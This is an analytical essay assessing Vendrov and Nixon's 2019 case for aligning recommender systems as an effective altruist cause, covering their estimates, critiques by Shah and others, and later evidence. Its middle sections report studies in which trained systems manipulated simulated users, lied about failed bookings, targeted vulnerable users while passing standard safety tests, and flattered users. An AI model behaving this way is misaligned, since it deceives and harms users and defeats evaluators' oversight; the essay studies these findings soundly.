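# Vendrov and Nixon's case for aligning recommender systems as an effective altruist cause

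## What Vendrov and Nixon proposed in 2019

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a user sees from a very large set. Examples include the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix. The software uses the user's past behavior, along with facts about the user and each candidate item, to estimate how likely the user is to do something measurable with that item, such as click on it, watch it or share it. It then sorts the candidates by that estimate, or by a weighted mix of several estimates, and shows the top of the list.

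Much depends on which behaviour the company chooses to predict. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) write in *What are you optimizing for?* that early systems often favoured the items a user was most likely to click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles over good content. Yahoo, Facebook and other companies then turned to "dwell time", which is how long a user stays on a page before returning to the list. This helps against clickbait, but Stray and colleagues warn that switching from clicks to time in the app could make the product more addictive. Clicks, time spent and daily active users are all measures of "engagement".

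In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (May 2019), Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued that engagement is only weakly related to what users care about, and that closing this gap is among the best causes open to effective altruists. Members of the effective altruism movement try to find out where money and working time do the most good, and the post appeared on their main discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum. A "cause area" is a problem they consider devoting money and careers to. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains in *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that they compare cause areas to find where an extra year of work has the greatest impact. Vendrov and Nixon therefore had to show that a programmer's year spent improving recommenders would do about as much good as one spent on the causes the movement already favoured.

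Vendrov and Nixon both worked in the industry, at Google. Nixon was at Google Brain, a deep-learning research group, and listed that affiliation a month earlier in Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Vendrov was a software engineer on Research and Search projects, according to a career profile, The Org's *Ivan Vendrov*. Their post carried a disclaimer that the views were their own. Google was evidently sensitive about the subject, since it kept both names off earlier versions of the 2021 paper, according to a footnote there.

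### What a better-aligned recommender would do

Vendrov and Nixon define recommender alignment as any work that leads widely used recommenders to fit their users' values better. This includes machine-learning methods that make better use of high-quality human feedback and interfaces that let people convey their preferences more fully. It also includes regulation, press criticism or an engineer's choice of employer, if these push companies towards better alignment.

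According to Vendrov and Nixon, a better-aligned system would give more weight to the user's "extrapolated volition", which is what the person would want with more information and more time to deliberate, and less to what the person feels like doing at that moment. It would also require less effort from the user for the same result. They point out that Facebook already let people rank particular friends' posts higher, but almost nobody did because setting up and maintaining such preferences took too much thought. Finally, a better-aligned system would carry a lower risk of strong unwanted effects, such as showing someone traumatising or highly manipulative material.

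Their examples are more concrete:

- A recommender could aim partly at an emotional state the user has chosen, for instance by detecting and filtering out text that predictably makes people angry.
- A conversational recommender could let users describe long-term goals in ordinary language, such as getting fit, getting into college or seeing more of their friends. It would then tilt its suggestions slightly that way, with more instructional videos or louder alerts about good events nearby.
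- Once a month the service could send users a summary of how their time had split between politics, sport, entertainment and education. Users would set the split they would prefer, and the recommender would steer towards it.

Vendrov and Nixon returned to the monthly summary two years later in a paper with Stray and other colleagues. They proposed a variant in which users reflect on the month's record and rate how well it matches their goals. They noted that some technology companies already used something similar, called "the regret test".

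Vendrov and Nixon did not set out a research plan. When a commenter asked what they were proposing, Vendrov, posting as IvanVendrov, replied that there were many plausible solutions, that ranking them had been out of scope, and that he and Nixon wanted collaborators for that work.

### The two benefits and their size

Vendrov and Nixon argue that aligning recommenders would improve users' lives and help with AGI alignment, the problem of making artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do most intellectual work) act as people intend. They call the help with AGI alignment the strongest argument for the cause. They think recommenders and AGI share several technical problems, and that recommenders let researchers test solutions quickly on enormous numbers of real people.

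Vendrov and Nixon begin their case for the benefit to users with the time people spend on these services. Facebook's users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than 1 billion in 2019, and Netflix reported 140 million in 2017. Those figures add up to 2.14 billion hours a day, but Vendrov and Nixon use 2.4 billion, which is equivalent to 100 million years of human life every year. They concede that recommenders do not drive all of this time, and offer the figure only as an order of magnitude.

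Next they assume that an hour on a current recommender is 1% worse, in experienced wellbeing, than an hour on an aligned one. That gives a loss of 1 million QALYs a year, where a QALY (quality-adjusted life year) is one year of life in full health. They cite no study for the 1%, saying only that it "seems conservative". It is equivalent to losing only 36 seconds of good life for each hour of use. Because the comparison is with a better recommender, a service can be well worth having and still incur the loss. The estimate excludes the much graver harms alleged at the start of the post, including addiction and political radicalisation, so it does not depend on the evidence for them. Vendrov and Nixon added a note in 2021 conceding that this evidence was weak.

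To estimate the spillover benefit for AI risk, Vendrov and Nixon start with 80,000 Hours' figure for the scale of that risk, 3 billion QALYs a year. They guess that solving recommender alignment would reduce the risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. That would be worth 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, roughly the same as the benefit to users.

### The scores

To compare the cause with others, Vendrov and Nixon converted these figures into the points that 80,000 Hours used at the time. 80,000 Hours scored each cause on scale (how much good a full solution would do), neglectedness (how few resources already go to the problem) and solvability (the percentage of the problem that doubling those resources would solve). It adopted this definition of solvability in February 2017, replacing a qualitative rating (80,000 Hours, 2017).

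The scores are logarithmic. Two extra points mean ten times as much, so adding scores does the work of multiplying the underlying quantities. Let Q be the QALYs at stake each year, f the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve, and n the number of people already on it full time. The rubric in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* then reduces to

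total score = 16 + 2 × log₁₀(Q × f ÷ n)

where Q × f ÷ n is the good that one extra worker does in a year. A total of 20 stands for 100 QALYs per extra worker, 24 for 10,000, and 28 for a million.

Vendrov and Nixon estimated that thousands of people worked on recommenders in ways that involved users' values, but that probably fewer than 100 worked full time on alignment rather than engagement. They therefore expressed neglectedness as a range, which they used for both benefits.

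| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned recommenders, direct benefit | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| AI risk, through spillover | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |
| AI risk, worked on directly (80,000 Hours) | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| Climate change (80,000 Hours) | | | | 20 |

If Vendrov and Nixon's case is taken at face value, the direct benefit alone makes aligning recommender systems at least as good a cause as climate change. The spillover benefit makes it nearly as good a cause as AI risk, which was near the top of effective altruism's list of priorities.

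### Where the scores go wrong

The table puts the spillover three points above the direct benefit at both ends of the range, a factor of about 30. But the two were estimated to be about equal in QALYs, and the same people would do the work in both cases, so the error is in the solvability column.

Under the rubric, solving 100% of a problem by doubling the effort earns 8 points, 10% earns 6, 1% earns 4, 0.1% earns 2 and 0.01% earns 0. Wiblin applied it this way in his 2017 AI risk profile for 80,000 Hours, giving solvability a 4 because doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1%. Vendrov and Nixon's spillover of 0.01% to 0.1% should therefore score 0 to 2, not the 2 to 3 they gave it. They scored the direct benefit too low. They expected that about 100 more people could solve a large fraction of the problem, and possibly all of it, in a few years. If a large fraction means 30% or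 more, the score should be 7 to 8, not 6 to 7. Correcting both scores nearly eliminates the spillover's lead, with totals of 21 to 24 for the direct benefit and 21 to 25 for the spillover.

Vendrov and Nixon thought that solving recommender alignment would solve 1% to 10% of the whole AGI alignment problem. They multiplied this by the 1% from Wiblin's profile to get 0.01% to 0.1%. But that 1% measures what doubling *AI safety* work would achieve, from a base of about $10 million a year. If aligning recommenders really solves 1% to 10% of the alignment problem, it removes something like 1% to 10% of the risk that the problem creates, so the multiplication by 1% is unnecessary. The spillover would then be worth 30 to 300 million QALYs a year.

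| Estimate | Share solved by doubling recommender work | Solvability under the rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit | about 30–100% | 7–8 | 21–24 |
| Spillover, with the extra 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 0–2 | 21–25 |
| Spillover, without it | 1–10% | 4–6 | 25–29 |

The bottom row is hard to believe. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on AI safety, so doubling that field and doubling recommender alignment would each take about the same number of recruits. Without the extra 1%, a hundred people who joined work on news feeds and video homepages would reduce AI risk one to ten times as much as a hundred new AI safety researchers.

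The multiplication works if we instead read Vendrov and Nixon's guess as a claim that recommender work would do 1% to 10% as much for AGI alignment as doubling alignment research itself. This is probably closer to a sensible number. But a hundred people working on recommenders would then do only as much for AGI alignment as one to ten people working on it directly, so anyone who was free to choose and cared only about AGI should work on AGI alignment. The spillover could still be a welcome extra for someone who cared about recommenders anyway, or who was much better suited to them, but it could not justify recommender work on its own, which is roughly how Vendrov and Nixon had used it.

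### How seriously the authors took their numbers

Vendrov and Nixon had little confidence in their scores. In a note under his own name, Vendrov wrote, "I have very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", but said he was computing them anyway. The two also gave about a 30% chance that their model of the world was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. In that model, companies will eventually align their recommenders, and outside research makes this happen sooner, by three years on their median estimate. The total gain to users would then be about 3 million QALYs, rather than 1 million a year indefinitely, but the scores don't account for this limit.

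Vendrov and Nixon also give wide ranges for the main inputs. They could easily see the direct loss being a hundred times larger or smaller than 1 million QALYs, which moves the score by four points either way. They could imagine worlds in which recommenders account for 0.1% of the alignment problem, or 90%. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less between two causes as "a close call", advises taking the totals with "a lot of salt", and warns that narrowly defined problems tend to outscore broad ones. Recommender alignment is much narrower than climate change. The organisation has since stopped using numerical scores for its list of problems. Arden, its website director, explained that the estimates had not really been driving its views and that the numbers gave "a misleading sense of precision".

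The remaining case is more modest than the one in the table. People spend so much time on these services that the direct benefit is worth having if a 1% difference in wellbeing is about right and a hundred people could do much about it. The comparison with AI risk depends on a fraction that nobody had measured.

The post still won third place and $250 in the forum's prize for May 2019, decided by seven judges' votes. In the prize announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2019) praised Vendrov and Nixon for a coherent account of how one might approach the problem, and for a "fascinating argument" linking features of commercial products to old problems in AI alignment. It also credited them with admitting how little confidence they had in specific figures, and with leaving a list of open questions for others to dispute. The writer of the announcement was less sure about the cause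 itself, and would not predict that improving YouTube's recommendations or fixing the News Feed would become a major focus of research in effective altruism.

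## Would work on recommenders help align AGI?

The spillover estimate depends on how much recommender alignment and AGI alignment have in common. Vendrov and Nixon list five shared technical problems and argue that recommenders are a good place to work on them.

### The five shared problems

A machine-learning system is robust if it never fails catastrophically, even on new inputs or ones chosen by an attacker. By 2019 researchers had proposed mathematical verification, training on inputs designed to cause errors, and "red teaming", in which people attack their own organisation's system to find its weaknesses. It was unclear which of these deserved the most effort. Recommenders offered a severe test because powerful organisations already attack them. Intelligence agencies try to use them to sway elections, and companies try to push their websites up the search results. Such attackers can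 spy on the company that runs the recommender or exploit software flaws it doesn't know about, and no in-house red team has comparable resources.

Vendrov and Nixon also wanted AI systems to learn people's values from language. They suspected that the amount of human feedback available would limit how well anyone could align an AI, and language carries more information per second than any other signal a person can give. More speculatively, they thought the information might also be better, since people learn their own values partly from stories, holy books and moral claims. They gave no particular reason to use recommenders to study this.

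Careful human judgments will still be scarce, so an AI will have to learn a lot from a few of them. One approach is active learning, where the system helps choose which examples a person should label. Safety researchers often tested such ideas on simulated robots or in gridworlds, tiny worlds made of squares. Recommenders have millions of users, whose feedback varies in quality and whose goals, such as getting fit, are much harder to specify than those in the tests.

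A safe AI may need to explain its choices accurately and ask people what they really want instead of guessing. Vendrov and Nixon thought conversational search and recommendation would be good places to try both.

The last shared problem is human factors, meaning the biases, strengths and limits of the people who supervise an AI. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that AI safety needs social scientists for this reason. In the "debate" proposal, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, which helps only if the judge can tell who is right. Recommender companies hold the largest records of real human decisions, and they constantly try new ways of combining many people's ratings and reviews.

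Vendrov and Nixon's case depends mainly on the fast feedback that recommenders provide at scale. They expected this feedback to weed out bad ideas sooner and give researchers better-calibrated intuitions. They also expected the first successes to attract money and talent, because a better recommender is valuable in itself. The argument is strongest for robustness and human factors, where a laboratory can't easily supply real attackers or a representative public.

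### Why not work on AGI directly?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, was unconvinced. He commented that people motivated mainly by AGI alignment should do whatever seems best for it, and he didn't expect that to be recommender work. He also didn't think personal fit would usually change the answer, since recommender alignment needs the same skills as some kinds of AGI alignment research. This point about skills removes most of the exception that the arithmetic had left for people much better suited to recommender work. To answer him, Vendrov and Nixon needed to show that people could learn something from recommender work that they couldn't learn by working on AGI alignment directly.

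Shah also doubted that much would transfer. He saw the core of the alignment problem as an AI that "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations it hasn't seen before, which he said recommenders don't do. Vendrov called this "the real crux" and replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the actions that lead to a chosen outcome. He argued that these systems could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards a goal, and that they constantly faced new situations because the world around them kept changing. Shah asked how he knew, and said most reinforcement learning systems seemed to him to be "repeating things that worked well in the past". He thought only the largest projects, such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, might be exceptions.

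Lê Nguyên Hoang, a researcher in Lausanne, argued that aligning recommenders may be harder than aligning AGI. Content creators adapt to every change in the ranking, much as websites adapt to search engines, so the problem changes as soon as anyone solves it. Researchers also have to specify the right objective without an AGI to help them, and someone has to persuade the leading companies to adopt it. Hoang thought this persuasion was as hard as the technical work and equally necessary for AGI. He therefore considered recommenders a perfect "practice playground" for research, advocacy and policy.

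Hoang's argument supports the claim that work on recommenders would transfer to AGI, but if aligning recommenders is as hard as he believed, Vendrov and Nixon's estimate of solvability is far too high. It is less clear what people would learn about AGI from solving the problem if it is as easy as Vendrov and Nixon hoped.

Whether recommender work would help align AGI also depends on the method used. A commenter called William_S advised steering the work towards methods that could scale to stronger AI, such as Iterated Amplification. In that scheme, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI, researchers train a new AI to match the answers, and the cycle repeats. If the recommender industry adopted such a method, many engineers outside AI safety would end up improving it. That opportunity could be lost if the industry chose a quicker fix that didn't scale. Vendrov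 thought amplification "very much worth trying" on recommenders, but he and Nixon had not committed themselves to any method, which leaves the benefit to AGI alignment to chance.

### Do recommenders plan?

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has since deployed the kind of system Vendrov had in mind. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe how it works. Eight models predict how a user will respond to each candidate video, for instance by watching for a long time, liking it or commenting. The reinforcement learning system chooses a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the app ranks videos by

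score = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₈x₈

where the x's are the predictions and the a's are the weights. The user gets the six videos with the highest scores. Training favours weights that lead people to reopen the app sooner, and it counts the gaps after later sessions as well, each discounted by 5% relative to the one before. The gap after the tenth session therefore still counts 63% as much as the gap after the first.

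Cai and colleagues randomly assigned users to this method or to a standard method of tuning the weights. After about 100 days, the test group opened the app 0.45% more often and had 0.2% more daily users. These changes are small, but Kuaishou treats a 0.1% gain in daily users as statistically significant.

Vendrov was right that recommenders of this type pursue a goal over many sessions. But this one can only adjust eight settings. It generalises from records of which settings came before a quick return, rather than searching through possible futures or devising a strategy for an unfamiliar situation. This is close to Shah's description.

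A system like that can still act in a way that looks a lot like planning. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that offered users 30 articles apiece, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made such users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

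Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action eventually brings. With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. Then it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with four types of user absent from training.

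The researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result is no evidence that real people respond this way. The manipulation also gained little, since a crude rule that tried sources at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most popular one earned similar rewards. Still, the algorithm gave up clicks early to collect more later. It did this without foresight, by repeating a three-stage manipulation that had worked before. Shah could therefore be right about how these systems operate while underrating what we can learn from them about one danger, that training for a reward can produce manipulation nobody asked for. These systems offer much less practice with an AI that invents a manipulation for the first time, in a situation unlike any in its training.

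Kasirzadeh and Evans also checked whether recommenders could use fixes from AGI safety research on agents that tamper with their own reward function. Most of these fixes assume that what the agent might tamper with doesn't affect what it observes next. In a recommender, the system might tamper with the user's opinions, which affect the clicks it learns from. One fix that could work in principle is to model the user's tastes at the start and reward recommendations that the model predicts the user would like. But a user who later became interested in politics of their own accord would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

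Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to get around this. Their simulated users gradually developed the preferences that the feed could most easily satisfy. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-run engagement scored 7.49, against 5.71 for a "myopic" one that considered only the next choice. But when Carroll and colleagues scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had started with, reinforcement learning scored −0.08 and the myopic system 1.99, so much of the extra engagement had come from changing users' tastes.

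They then trained a version to also satisfy users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. Its engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21. It did nearly as well when trained on a model of users learned from past behaviour, which is all a real company would have. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that real tastes may change in more complicated ways. The random feed also only roughly approximates how people would change if left alone.

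### When chatbots learn from their users

Chatbot companies face a similar temptation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence when users wanted it to. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they couldn't see the errors and disliked hearing about them.

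In another experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between it and the original model. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

These experiments come closer to Shah's idea of deliberate action than any news feed does. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning in private, it sometimes described manipulating users, usually for the users' own supposed good. Williams and colleagues note that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. All the users were simulated, and some scenarios were contrived.

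OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal, alongside several other changes. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Users in small trials had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Vendrov and Nixon had made the same criticism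 of recommenders and proposed much the same remedy.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes it to flaws in the human ratings used for training, and shows that a measured bias in the resulting reward predicts which way a model's behaviour will drift. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) attribute most of it to earlier stages of training. They tested three open models after each stage. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had just after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

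Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two behaviours with different origins. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in a question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. These models mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected, but every version with further training changed its answer more often.

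The findings can be reconciled because training on preferences can increase or reduce flattery, depending on what the ratings reward. Yang and colleagues studied fixed sets of ranked answers, not a live stream of users' ratings. The work of Williams and colleagues and the GPT-4o episode both concern users' own approval, which is also what most recommenders optimise. The parallel with recommenders is good in those cases, but it is much less useful for understanding the flattery a model learns from its training text.

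### How the work could backfire

Vendrov and Nixon conceded three ways their cause could increase the risk from AI. One was false confidence. If people came to see recommenders as empathetic and trustworthy, they might hand more decisions to AI, even though the recommenders' alignment methods could stop working on more capable systems. Williams and colleagues later found a small-scale example. When they mixed ordinary safety training into their experiment, the model did better on standard safety tests, but its harmful behaviour barely improved.

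Partial alignment could also make faults harder to spot. A feed that filters out anger might hide justified anger, such as anger over genocide or the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina. The later experiments support this concern too. When Williams and colleagues used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead nudged users out of wanting to book.

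The third risk was dual use. A company that knows how to reduce users' anger could also increase it, and one that understands their long-term goals can use that knowledge to become a bigger part of their lives. It could also bury criticism of itself. The method of Carroll and colleagues has this problem, because a model that predicts how a feed will change people's tastes would be just as useful to someone who wanted to change them.

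A commenter added that Vendrov and Nixon were underrating the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. The commenter gave no details, but the concern is reasonable, because better language understanding and more efficient use of feedback make an AI more capable as well as easier to align. The danger would be serious only if advances made on recommenders spread to general AI, and since 2019 advances have mostly spread from general AI to recommenders.

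### Which way the methods flowed

Kuaishou built its retention system from general reinforcement learning techniques. It has also adopted the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to select candidate videos. *KuaiFormer* (2024) reports that this raised watch time by 0.13% to 0.41% in the app's three largest settings during a week-long test on 10% of users. Research on recommender safety has also borrowed from general AI safety research. Carroll and colleagues started from work on preventing AI agents from causing side effects, and Kasirzadeh and Evans used diagrams designed for analysing agents' incentives.

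Language models, meanwhile, became the main place to work on most of the five shared problems, and this work didn't depend on first improving recommender systems. People now state their goals to a chatbot in ordinary language, and it can ask what they mean. OpenAI trains its models on written examples of ideal responses and then on several reward signals, and red-teams its most advanced models before release. William_S worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, partly on training language models to find mistakes in other models' output, a direct attempt to extend what humans can supervise.

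The argument from fast feedback has held up worst. In 2019, a researcher who wanted to test an idea on huge numbers of people had few options besides recommenders. By the spring of 2025, chatbots also offered fast feedback at that scale. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, and it recognised that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic within two days of completing the rollout.

Some things did pass from recommenders to general AI. Williams and colleagues note that recommender companies had long trained their systems on users' reactions, and that chatbot companies now have similar incentives. Concern that such training leads to manipulation carried over too. Carroll and Dragan studied manipulation by recommenders in 2022 and by language models in 2024, and the later paper cites the recommender experiments as earlier evidence of the same problem. This is a real spillover, but it falls far short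 of solving 1% to 10% of AGI alignment. It also came from studying how recommenders could go wrong, which researchers could do in simulation without improving any real recommender.

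## Do recommenders cause the harm, and would changing them help?

If little of the work carries over to AGI alignment, recommender alignment has to be worth doing for the sake of users and society. Vendrov and Nixon opened their post with the harms to both, calling recommenders "extremely addictive" and listing damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation among the side effects. They quoted Chamath Palihapitiya, who once ran user growth at Facebook, as saying that "dopamine-driven feedback loops" were destroying how society works.

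### The evidence for harm

Shah thought the four links that Vendrov and Nixon gave for these claims established very little. For harm to relationships, they had linked a paper on what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. Shah saw no connection, and noted that the paper, if anything, described people using Facebook to maintain relationships. The abstract of another linked paper did say that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but he was wary of relying on one study and asked why anyone should blame recommenders when email could just as easily be the cause. The other two links were news articles, which he ignored because he considered such articles "roughly uncorrelated with the truth".

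That principle is too harsh, since a news article can report good research. But Shah's objections to the two papers don't depend on it, and he had also seen specific arguments against the claim about radicalisation.

Shah had the same trouble with the argument made by Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and probably the best-known critic of recommenders. When Harris appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin pointed out that bad things also happen on WhatsApp, which has no advertising or recommender, and asked whether this suggested the problem lay elsewhere. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and said it was causing mass lynchings. He seemed to think this supported his argument, but Shah thought it weakened it.

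Shah said he was unconvinced either way about whether recommenders cause harm, and that other people's confidence annoyed him. He found a different theory more plausible than the usual ones: people now see the worst behaviour of their political opponents picked out from hundreds of millions of people instead of thousands, and their intuitions haven't adjusted. He added that he would check whether this was true before building a career on it.

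An earlier commenter had called Palihapitiya's statement unwarranted and quoted a study in which digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. Scientific American's *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation* attributes this line of research to Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who found that technology use was no more closely associated with lower wellbeing in teenagers than eating potatoes was. The article also describes a meta-analysis by Jeffrey Hancock that found an overall effect of 0.01, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Teens and Screens* reports that Przybylski's team followed more than 12,000 adolescents and found that social media use did not strongly predict their satisfaction with life.

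These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that recommenders are destroying society. They are much less relevant to the estimate of 1 million QALYs a year, because Orben and Przybylski compared people who used more technology with people who used less, whereas Vendrov and Nixon compared an hour on today's recommenders with an hour on better ones. The research is also limited because four-fifths of the studies in this field looked at people at only one point in time.

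On radicalisation, the same commenter cited an analysis of YouTube's late-2019 algorithm, which found that it recommended almost no conspiracy theorists or white identitarians and benefited mainstream partisan channels such as Fox News. The analysis was apparently by Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, who had categorised nearly 800 political channels. McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, objected that their results hold only for new users with no viewing history. This is a serious limitation, because the fear was that YouTube uses what it learns about a viewer's tastes to recommend stronger versions of what they already like.

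However, later research has mostly gone against the "rabbit hole" theory. *Is the YouTube algorithm radicalizing you?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the evidence as still split in 2021. In 2024, researchers quoted in Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* wrote that no studies supported the "alarming claims of radicalization" in early anecdotes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites findings that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. In another set of experiments, altering more than 125,000 YouTube recommendations substantially changed what people watched but had limited short-term effects on their policy views.

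None of this shows that YouTube was harmless in 2016 or 2017. By the time these researchers studied the site, it had reduced the reach of radicalising material, largely by deleting the videos.

### The correction

On 18 October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to the post in which they credited Shah, called the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders "quite weak and speculative", and said that their main argument did not strongly depend on those harms. Vendrov told Shah that he had come to this view over the previous year and should have given the harms less prominence, but he didn't think that being wrong about them would change the conclusion.

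He was right about the arithmetic, because the 1 million QALYs left these harms out. But Shah thought the harms were the post's only evidence that anything was wrong with recommenders. Without them, the direct benefit rests on a 1% difference in wellbeing that Vendrov and Nixon had assumed.

### Which changes would do good?

One could argue that any improvement to recommenders is worth a lot because they reach so many people, whether or not they do any special harm now. Shah anticipated this argument and answered that someone with no clear problem to fix would have "huge sign uncertainty" about any change, meaning that they couldn't tell whether it would do more good than harm.

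Suppose a change has a probability p of producing a benefit B, and otherwise does an equal amount of damage. Its expected benefit is

(2p − 1) × B

If p is 60%, the change is worth a fifth of B. If p is 50%, it is worth nothing however many people use the product, because more users increase the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

Vendrov called this objection "closer to a crux". He replied that some changes were likely to be hugely positive in most possible worlds, including those where recommenders cause no particular problem. The three he named were training recommenders on what users think of their choices after reflection, letting people talk to recommenders in ordinary language, and opening the systems' internals to researchers. Each would also teach people which ways of interacting with an AI lead to good outcomes.

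Shah then described how each of the three could go wrong.

- A company collects as many reflective judgments as it can afford, a few thousand, and trains a model to predict them. That isn't enough data. The model has learned that encouraging people to do what they want is good, so it strongly recommends posts that encourage suicidal people to kill themselves.
- The company has enough judgments, but they come from an unrepresentative group who disapprove of mindless fun. The product becomes nearly unusable for everyone who wanted some.
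- The judgments are representative, but people are bad at making them. They reject all their "unvirtuous" fun, find what remains dull, and leave.
- People use the language interface to look for examples of their opponents behaving terribly. They don't mean to be one-sided, but they never search for evidence in the other direction, and polarisation rises far above its old level.
- Outsiders inspect the recommender and find gender bias. Any replacement would also be biased by some measure, because mathematicians have proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness generally can't all hold at once. The company gives up on recommendations altogether, and everyone is worse off.

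Shah called these stories, and he wasn't claiming that good changes were impossible. A company could catch the first two by trying the new system on a small group and looking at what it recommends. The third and fourth are more worrying because users would be getting what they had asked for, which makes the problem harder to catch. The GPT-4o update passed its small trials for the same reason. Testing reduces sign uncertainty only if it measures something better than approval.

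A commenter suggested letting "mini-publics", small representative groups of citizens who deliberate together, decide what a recommender should aim for. They might decide, for example, that the recommender should favour material that bridges political divides. Shah agreed that this could help but saw no strong reason to think it would. Asking citizens about every item would cost far too much, so a model would still have to predict their judgments, and the first two failures could still happen. Bridging would probably avoid the third, but he could imagine a different failure: since politics almost always divides people, the recommender might stop showing political news, and the public would become extremely ignorant.

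Hoang had made a similar complaint about existing recommenders. He used the term "mute news" for important problems that get little attention because recommenders show people other things. Giving recommenders a goal that sounds harmless could make this neglect worse.

### Does ranking by engagement make people more hostile?

Experiments on real feeds can partly answer these questions. The largest early ones took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, and their results came out in 2023. Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with one that put the newest posts first, and measured users' attitudes over up to three months. They found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people who support the other party. A related experiment that reduced posts from politically like-minded sources also found no effect.

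These experiments found no sign that the ranking politically harmed individual users, at least compared with showing the newest posts first. But as Milli and colleagues point out, the experiments could not capture how ranking changes what people write. If angry posts get more attention, people learn to write angry posts, and those appear in everybody's feed, including the chronological ones. The experiments also do not show whether a third kind of ranking would do better than both.

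In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States to study what Twitter's engagement-based ranking selects. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated every tweet without knowing which set it came from.

The differences below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

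| Engagement ranking compared with newest first | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

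The last two rows bear on Vendrov and Nixon's claim that engagement is only weakly related to what users care about. For tweets in general, people slightly preferred the engagement-ranked selection to the chronological one. For political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, even though Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking keeps people on the site for longer. This evidence supports the claim fairly well for politics but only weakly elsewhere.

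Milli and colleagues audited what Twitter's ranking shows, without changing anyone's feed. They found that the ranking favoured divisive tweets that users said they could do without, and that those tweets made users feel slightly worse about their political opponents at that moment. Milli and colleagues say these feelings may not last. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

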